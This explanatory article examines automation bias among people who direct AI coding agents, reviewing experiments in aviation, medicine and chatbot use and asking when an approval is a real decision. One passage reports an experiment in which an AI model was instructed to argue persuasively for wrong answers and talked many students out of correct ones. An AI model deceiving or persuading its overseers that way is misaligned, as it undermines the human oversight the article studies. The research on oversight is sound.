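# Automation bias and the human director of AI agents: who decides what is built, refused and stopped

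## What is automation bias, and what counts as a real decision?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how people work with flight computers, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, process control and military command. It now matters to anyone who directs AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. The director gives agents their goals and answers for what they produce. Because agents do most of the work between human choices, it is unclear how much the director still decides about what they build, what they must not build and when they stop.

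Suppose a director runs five coding agents on a small product that shops use to take card payments and send refunds. One agent builds the refund page. Another compares the product's records with the bank's every night. A third is moving the transaction history to a new database, trying each step on a test copy and correcting its own script when a step fails. A fourth writes the rules that hold back suspicious payments, and a fifth writes tests for the other agents' code. The director starts all five in the morning and moves between their windows for the rest of the day.

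The director's first chance to decide is when setting the goal, which here is that shops should be able to refund a payment in full or in part, and that no agent may touch live customer money. This goal also sets the scope, meaning what the agents are to do and the limits within which they may do it. Before an agent begins, it can propose a plan for the director to accept or reject, which is called plan approval. While the agent works, the director may receive a permission prompt, which is a request to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. When the work is finished, the director can read it, try it out, send it back or release it. The director can also stop an agent at any moment.

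*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes similar entry points from the software designer's side: checkpoints written into the specification, requests from an agent when it is uncertain, and manual review when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual. It recommends letting routine work within the declared limits run without a person, partly because frequent or hurried approval requests make review worse. However, Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that several coding agents still ask a person to allow or deny commands whose consequences the person cannot realistically judge in the time available. A second AI model increasingly vets such requests, and where it allows or blocks actions in the director's place, it is an automated permission check.

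### Commission, omission and complacency

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias causes. One is the commission error, which is doing something wrong because the system advised or proposed it. For example, the refund agent might propose retrying any refund that times out. The card processor's documentation, open in the next tab, contains a warning that a timed-out refund may have gone through anyway. The director approves the proposal, and some customers get their money twice. Skitka's definition applies whether the director never looks at the documentation or reads it and follows the agent's proposal anyway.

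An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an agent compares records with the bank's and reports no discrepancies, but it has been skipping payments in Japanese yen, a currency without decimal places. The director does not notice that the totals on the dashboard do not match. If the tests pass, the fault is also a silent defect, an error in finished work that the available tests do not reveal.

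Complacency means monitoring a system less because it seems reliable. For example, a director might stop opening nightly reports after three weeks of clean ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Anyone running five agents at once has tasks competing for their attention all day.

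Under-reliance on automation deserves the same attention as over-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". A director can direct badly without showing automation bias, for example by rewriting good fraud rules by hand or rejecting every plan for a month after one bad release.

The idea of automation bias came from aviation. By the 1990s, flight management computers flew the aircraft, worked out fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed faults, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) discussed automation bias and countermeasures to it. Lisanne Bainbridge had pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the monitoring role they are worst at. An automated aid can still improve performance overall, even if people miss more of the events it fails to report. In one of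 Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events on the instruments. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it, but they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68.

The experimenters told those students that the aid could err and that the gauges were always right. The director of the payments product has no such gauge, because one of the five agents wrote the tests and each agent summarizes its own work. This makes errors harder to count afterwards, and a count would not show whether the director had decided anything. Judging that requires a standard for the decision itself.

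### Conditions for effective oversight

The closest thing to a standard comes from work on human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. For example, the director oversees the database move by watching the trial run and holding the credentials to cancel it. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

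In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They name four conditions a person must meet for oversight to do this rather than only appear to.

**Causal power** means that the person can change the outcome. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is the right to object in a workplace that ignores objections by default. An unattractive option still counts as a real one. For example, the director can halt the database move at noon even if that would take the shops offline for an hour.

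**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The director doesn't need perfect knowledge. They can leave most of the database script unread, but they have to know whether the move can be reversed.

**Self-control** means being able to choose any of the available options and carry it out. Exhaustion can take it away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, but having to act fast does not. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who has milliseconds to stop a robot from injuring a factory worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they concede in a footnote that it could be called an instinctive jolt.

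**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risks. A director whose bonus depends on a Friday launch may understand a defect and have the power to hold the release, but still let it go out. Designers can do least about this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which uses the same four conditions, says designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

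On this account, a person is morally responsible if they have power, knowledge and self-control, and is an effective overseer if they also have fitting intentions. Some evidence suggests that people see their own role in similar terms. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These results concern people's perceptions and don't show whether having a choice improved anyone's oversight.

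Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They list automation bias among the obstacles to it. In their scheme, automation bias damages knowledge, self-control and intentions, but not causal power. This makes it hard to see from outside, because every button still works, the director presses the buttons, and the log fills up with approvals.

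### Tracking and tracing

While Sterz and colleagues look at the person, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look at the whole arrangement of people and machines. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons. Many governments had called for "meaningful human control" over these weapons without a theory of what that meant. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person's task may only be to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

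Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, which is tested by asking how the system would behave if those were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base this test on the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. They give the example of a program that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies with good results. The program relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The payments product can pass its checks for a similarly irrelevant reason. If the refund agent avoids double refunds only because no test payment has ever timed out, its behaviour does not track the director's reason, which is that customers should get their money back once.

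Tracing requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system who is in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody has both kinds of understanding. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same problem arises if the company behind the coding agents knows that they often mishandle currencies but considers this the customer's problem, while the director accepts the blame in advance but doesn't know about the errors.

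Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. People can also exercise control beforehand, by planning an operation properly or even by changing the surroundings. A city can give self-driving vehicles their own lanes, for example, so that they avoid encounters with cyclists that they cannot handle. By the same reasoning, a director who never gives the agents the key to live accounts may have more control than one who answers a hundred permission prompts. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can weigh everything that a sound decision to deploy such a weapon requires, however strict the official procedure. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because they are in control of it.

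### The test for a real decision

It follows from these two accounts that a workable test of a real decision is whether the person making it understands the proposal, can effectively refuse it, and would answer differently if it were bad. The first condition comes from epistemic access and tracing. The second requires causal power and the self-control to use it. The third applies tracking to the director's own answer, and it also depends on the director's intentions, because someone who wants the release whatever its flaws will approve anything. Lumbroso similarly defines a rubber stamp as approval by someone who "would have said yes regardless" of the content.

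The database agent presents a plan to copy the transactions in batches, keep the old database readable for a week, and switch over on Sunday night. The director reads it, checks that refunds issued during the copying will reach both databases, and replies "yes". As Lumbroso says, a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. This approval counts as a real decision because the agent would have held off if the director had said no, and the director can name what would have led to a no, such as a switch-over on Saturday afternoon, when the shops are busiest.

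The same day, the director is halfway through the fraud rules when the twelfth permission prompt in an hour appears, for a long command that clears temporary files. The director clicks "allow" without reading the folder name at the end of the command. The "deny" button works, but the director would have clicked "allow" even if the folder had contained the live database. The approval therefore fails the test, even though the command turns out to be harmless. The director had formal authority (the right to decide) both times, but had real authority (actual influence over what is decided) only for the database plan.

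Whether someone "would have answered differently" is hard to check because it describes something that did not happen. Lumbroso proposes recording with every consequential choice the condition that would have reversed it, so that a third party can change that condition and see whether the choice changes. A record without such a condition does not prove that the choice was a rubber stamp, since there may have been a good reason that nobody wrote down. A stated condition may also be invented, which is why he wants it tested. This test is feasible with an AI model, because one can give the altered brief to the same model in a new session, but nobody can rerun a human director's decision from the same starting point.

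It is tempting to look at the approval rate instead, and a director who approves 97 proposals in 100 does sound like a rubber stamp. But most of the proposals may be good. The rate is a sum of two parts:

approval rate = (share of good proposals × chance of approving a good one) + (share of bad proposals × chance of approving a bad one)

Suppose 98 of every 100 proposals are good. A careful director who approves 99% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones has an approval rate of 97.2%. A director who reads nothing and denies 3% of proposals at random has nearly the same rate, 97%, but stops only 3% of the bad proposals, while the careful director stops 90%. A lower approval rate would not by itself be more reassuring, because the director might be refusing good work. The important difference between the two directors is how they respond to bad proposals, and 100 ordinary proposals include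 only two of those. Experimenters solve this by planting a known number of errors in known places, as Skitka did when she included six missing alerts and six wrong instructions among her 100 events.

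## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

The earliest figures come from flight simulators. In Skitka's student experiment, the automated aid gave six wrong instructions, for example by reporting that a gauge had entered its red zone when the gauge showed a normal reading. The students who had the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%), and 23% of them followed all six. They could have checked by glancing at another part of the same screen.

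These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. So people can follow bad advice without overestimating the accuracy of its source. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the student research, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said it should cause alarm about cockpit design. That is fair for the events the aid got wrong, but the students with the aid still did better overall.

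Professional pilots make these errors too. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerized aircraft fly scenarios in which relying on the automation could lead to omission and commission errors. Requiring some pilots to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, Mosier and colleagues found afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots check, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing readings that confirmed the automation's message when no such readings had appeared, so a person's own account of having checked is weak evidence that they did.

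### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors follow wrong advice as well, but the size of the effect varies widely between studies. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 systematic review covered 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction. According to the summary by Ethical Psychology (2026), wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would get 20 of 100 cases wrong without advice would get about 25 wrong with bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) credits the same figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera and describes the research behind it as limited. That research covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs.

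Dratsch and colleagues reported a far larger effect in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked on the standard scale, after a supposed AI product suggested a rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

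Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because some of the radiologists' 80% accuracy may have come from following good suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study didn't measure how they would have done alone.

Measuring accuracy before and after the advice avoids this problem. A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this method. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Students' accuracy rose by about as much, 13.0 points, but fell by twice as much, 9.6 points.

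Automation bias can cause fewer errors than the tool prevents. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI images. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, which cut their error rate from 12.8% to 3.6%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias.

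### Answers from a chatbot

Unlike older clinical aids, which mostly gave a rating or a warning, a chatbot gives an answer with reasons, in fluent prose, on almost any subject. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people use such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

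Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

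People given a chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

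The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's effect, because many of the people who followed its wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where people didn't open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they used it.

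The same figures also show that a poor adviser can help people on hard puzzles. If the chatbot were wrong on half of the puzzles, average accuracy would be about 51%, compared with the 46% people achieved alone. On questions that people usually get right, an adviser with the same error rate could easily lower their accuracy.

In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy overall, but people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 for each correct answer, got a lottery entry, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback.

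Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but do not end it. The rejection rates support this, but wrong answers lowered accuracy more with payment and feedback than without. With them, people solved 64.2% of puzzles unaided and 45.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong, a loss of about 19 points. Without them, people solved 42.4% and 30.7%, a loss of about 12. These losses are rough estimates because the unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person. People given payment and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers, but they had also become better at the puzzles, so each wrong answer they followed was more likely to replace a correct one.

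### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people stop listening to an adviser that keeps getting things wrong only if somebody tells them it was wrong. Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model, GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The model had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false.

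In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 95% of students in the fifth, and one that had been wrong in all four still persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the reliable and unreliable assistants persuaded nearly the same share, 90% and 89%. In both experiments, students had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question, which makes persuasion easier. The researchers estimate that about 40% of students would have switched answers by chance.

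In the third experiment, the last question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some of the 420 students discussed the question with the assistant, while others saw only one line claiming that the wrong answer was correct. The table gives the share who abandoned their correct answer.

| How the assistant advised, and its record on the earlier questions | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
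|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

Each figure comes from only 39 to 61 students, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. But the effect of feedback on conversations is clear, and so is the effect of conversation itself, which persuaded 42% of students overall, compared with 17% for the one-line hint.

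Two thirds of the students who had seen the assistant proved right four times then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. It is hard to call this simply irrational, because the assistant had just corrected two of their confident mistakes. They had reason to trust it somewhat, and could not have known that the experimenters had reversed its instructions for the last question. The 48% is more worrying, because those students had received only wrong advice and either had not noticed or had not acted on what they noticed.

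Even without feedback, the students were harder to persuade when the assistant was wrong. Across the first two experiments, in the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident about these questions, so they presumably knew enough to see through some of the bad arguments. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance on the assistant started high and fell with evidence of mistakes. They had expected students to be wary at first and to build up trust.

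This also tested deliberate persuasion. An AI that gets a currency conversion wrong by accident hasn't been instructed to defend the error, and might retract it when questioned. The results for conversations are therefore closer to what a deliberately misleading AI could achieve than to the effect of ordinary errors.

### The same advice from a person

None of these experiments shows that people followed wrong advice because it came from a machine, since people follow wrong advice from each other too. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants, and the AI may have been more persuasive simply because it argued better.

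Isolating the effect of the machine requires keeping the advice the same and changing only its apparent source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an AI system. A list marked every answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for half of the teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for the other half, making it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

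Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' field, county and background, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point average. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

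The effect is real but modest. On average, teachers in both groups corrected about half of the harsh error, and the AI label lowered the student's score by less than a third of a point. The teachers also rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, including on ability, so the effect does not amount to a general deference to machines. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

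The AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, and little or none among the others. This could be a problem for an organization that asks its most enthusiastic AI users to check AI. However, the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them. The teachers also had little at stake, since the grade was fictional and their reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity.

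### When people reject good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it would do better than a person. Shaw and Nave trace the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes the same paper as showing that people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a human's. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse, "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's.

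Both findings have held up, in different circumstances. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies to work out when each occurs. Its explanation is that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. People readily use AI to forecast stock trends, for example, according to MIT Sloan. By contrast, most of the teachers in Greece who added a critical comment worried that an AI grader would miss personal circumstances such as illness or trouble at home.

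A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), drew on 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also concluded that this aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Both meta-analyses concern people's attitudes and preferences, so they can't show how often someone rejects a correct answer. A person can dislike AI graders and still leave the AI's grade unchanged, as some of the teachers did.

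Radiologists provide more direct evidence of under-reliance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and extra patient information for others. The patient information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

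Suppose a radiologist thinks from the image that a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output is eight times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. If the output is new evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds by eight, which gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. A radiologist who gives the evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by the square root of eight, about 2.8, and gets 41%. At 41%, the radiologist might send home a patient they would have treated at 67%.

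The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Often it is not, because both may rest on the same faint shadow in the image, and multiplying by the full eight would then count that shadow twice. The same radiologist can therefore give too little weight to a prediction based on new evidence and too much to one that only repeats their own reading.

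Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This challenges the assumption that adding a human check to a good system improves it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that assessed whether social science research was reproducible. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

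### Telling bias from sensible trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias occurs with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Much of the evidence came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The mammography experiment is a strong exception, so expertise does not fully protect people from automation bias.

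On this evidence, people rely too much on automated advice when they are unsure of their own answer, when nobody tells them how earlier advice turned out, and when the advice comes with a persuasive argument. They rely on it too little when they have just seen the machine fail, when a decision seems to call for personal knowledge, or when they have already formed an expert opinion. One person could do both in a day. A director might accept an agent's explanation of the bank's file format, which they don't know well, and an hour later reject its sound fraud rule because they have handled fraud for years.

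Counting how often people follow wrong advice cannot separate bias from reasonable trust. If an adviser is right 99 times in 100 and checking is slow, following it without checking may be sensible, even though it means following all its mistakes. In the Greek experiment, every grade teachers were shown was wrong, so a teacher who distrusts all such grades could have performed best. That teacher would do harm in a school where most of the grades are right.

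Studies therefore need cases of both kinds. On a question with two possible answers, a person who always follows the advice is right exactly as often as the adviser. Second-guessing the adviser improves on this only if

share of advice that is wrong × chance of rejecting wrong advice > share of advice that is right × chance of rejecting right advice

Second-guessing automated advice helps only if a person catches more mistakes than they introduce. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. When half the advice is wrong, people who reject answers at these rates catch about ten mistakes per 100 answers and reject fewer than four right answers. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, they would catch two mistakes and reject between six and seven right answers, so they would do better to accept everything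 it said. At these rates, second-guessing helps only when the adviser is right less than about 73% of the time.

The calculation overstates the benefit of second-guessing, since rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee finding the right one. People may also become more or less suspicious as an adviser's error rate changes, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from experiments in which a third or half of the advice is wrong. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If refunding customers twice costs the shops far more than delaying a sound refund page by an hour, the director should reject more of the agents' proposals than the calculation implies, even though some of the rejected ones will be good.

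## Why do capable people stop checking?

The students in Skitka's flight experiment followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. They could easily have checked them, so lack of ability doesn't explain this. Psychologists point to attention, trust, first impressions and fatigue, which reduce checking even in people who are good at it. A rival explanation is that most checks find nothing, so a sensible person skips many of them.

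### Attention, trust and first impressions

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency and automation bias with a single model based mainly on attention. When people are too busy to attend to everything, they take attention away from the automated task because it usually goes well without them. They look at it less often, or look without taking much in. Usually nothing bad happens, which seems to confirm that looking was unnecessary, so they look even less next time. Noticing a failure reverses this, but until then they make both omission and commission errors. The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners.

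The director of the payments product has to spend the morning on design choices for the refund page and talk at length with a shop owner about the fraud rules. Meanwhile, the agent that compares the product's records with the bank's produces one green line a night. The director can reasonably look at that line last, and can easily stop opening the report behind it.

Three weeks of clean nightly reports are weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than they seem. An agent that fails one night in 20 still has about a one-in-three chance of 21 clean nights in a row. Reports also look clean when the director misses errors. If a director catches only one error in seven, an agent that gets 7% of its tasks wrong will seem to get 1% wrong. Directors who check poorly therefore see fewer errors and have more apparent reason to trust their agents.

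Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, expected that industrial plant operators would no longer monitor automatic controls effectively once the controls had worked acceptably for a long time. The classic countermeasure was to make operators keep a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "allow" takes even less thought. Trust can also build quickly. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, after only four confirmed successes, an assistant talked two thirds of students out of an answer they had been almost sure of.

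Anchoring affects a decision before any of this has time to develop. People tend to start from the first number or plan they see and adjust it too little. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring may help explain why the teachers in Greece corrected only about half of the error in a harsh grade. All the teachers in that experiment saw a grade, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

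A plan contains more anchors than a grade does. A director reviewing the plan for the database move might argue for smaller batches and for keeping the old database for ten days instead of a week, without asking whether the old transactions need to move. The plan can also distort the later review. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. They also report that these developers assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which check small pieces of the code separately.

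### Looking for something that is rarely there

Even a person who keeps watching gets worse at spotting faults. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments from around 1950 as evidence that nobody, however motivated, can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults and that alarms have to do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

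Capable people may stop checking because they are tired rather than bored. Grier (2003) presents evidence that watching is hard work. People who do it report a heavy workload, restlessness, fatigue and headaches, which fits the idea that prolonged effort drains their capacity to pay attention. If so, a director may miss a fault late in the afternoon despite having tried to pay attention all day.

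In these classic vigilance experiments, the signal appears only briefly, whereas most of what a director checks, such as a plan or permission prompt, stays on the screen until the director answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) draws the same distinction for radiologists and airport screeners, who examine images that stay visible until they choose to move on. Their task is difficult because the things they look for are rare.

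In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in a clutter of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. When tools were rare, people also took much less time to decide that a picture contained none.

When targets are rare, people seem to demand more evidence before saying that one is present, and to stop searching sooner (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). Demanding more evidence is partly sensible. Suppose a shadow on a mammogram is eight times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without. If half of the women screened have cancer, a woman with the shadow has an 89% chance of having it. In ordinary screening, where about four women in 1,000 have cancer, her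 chance is 3%. A radiologist who demands more evidence in the second case will miss more cancers but frighten far fewer healthy women.

The effect occurs in real clinics too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%. People miss even more when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

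Some of these misses happen because people respond too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people who rarely see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and often realize a moment later that they were wrong. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. A director who clicks "allow" and then notices the folder name has made the same kind of mistake, but cannot correct it if the command has already deleted the folder.

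None of these people were reading code, so it is an inference that directors miss rare faults for the same reasons. The inference seems fair, because a director also sees a long run of harmless cases and decides when to stop looking. If it is right, a better agent can be harder to check, because its rare mistakes are spread among more good work.

### When a check costs more than it saves

All of this treats a skipped check as a lapse, but it may be a good use of time. Reading a proposal before approving it pays only if

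p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the proposal would cause harm, d is the chance that reading it would reveal the harm, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and c is the cost of reading.

Suppose one permission prompt in 1,000 would cause a $2,000 loss if approved. Reading a prompt takes the director 30 seconds, which costs $0.83 at $100 an hour. If the director catches half of the harmful commands, reading a prompt prevents $1.00 of losses on average, more than it costs. If the director catches only 13.6% of them, a rate taken from research on people who oversee agents, reading prevents $0.27, and it would be better to approve without reading. At that rate, reading 1,000 prompts would take more than eight hours, worth $830, and prevent $272 of losses.

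Reading the prompts is worth the director's time only if they catch at least about 42% of harmful commands. The expected loss from each prompt is only $2, so spending more than 72 seconds on one isn't worthwhile even for a director who catches every harmful command.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related objection to the research on complacency. They argued that nobody can call a person complacent without first working out how often that person should have looked. Someone who checks at the best possible rate will still miss some faults. Suppose a warning appears in an agent's window for ten minutes before new output pushes it off the screen. A director who looks every half hour will miss two thirds of such warnings. If the other four agents need the rest of that half hour, the director is checking at the right rate, and a missed warning is bad luck. By the same standard,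 someone who checks more often than the best rate is too suspicious, even if they catch everything.

Bagheri's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this idea to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. The results partly support both sides. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so in that simulation there was no good reason to look less at a reliable system. When Bagheri applied the model to earlier data, people with consistently reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

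A director calculating whether a check is worth its cost is likely to leave things out, most seriously the harm to other people. If a bad refund command costs the company $2,000 and costs shops and their customers another $6,000, reading the prompt is worth $1.09 even for the director who catches 13.6%. A director who counts only the company's loss will skip a check that the customers would want.

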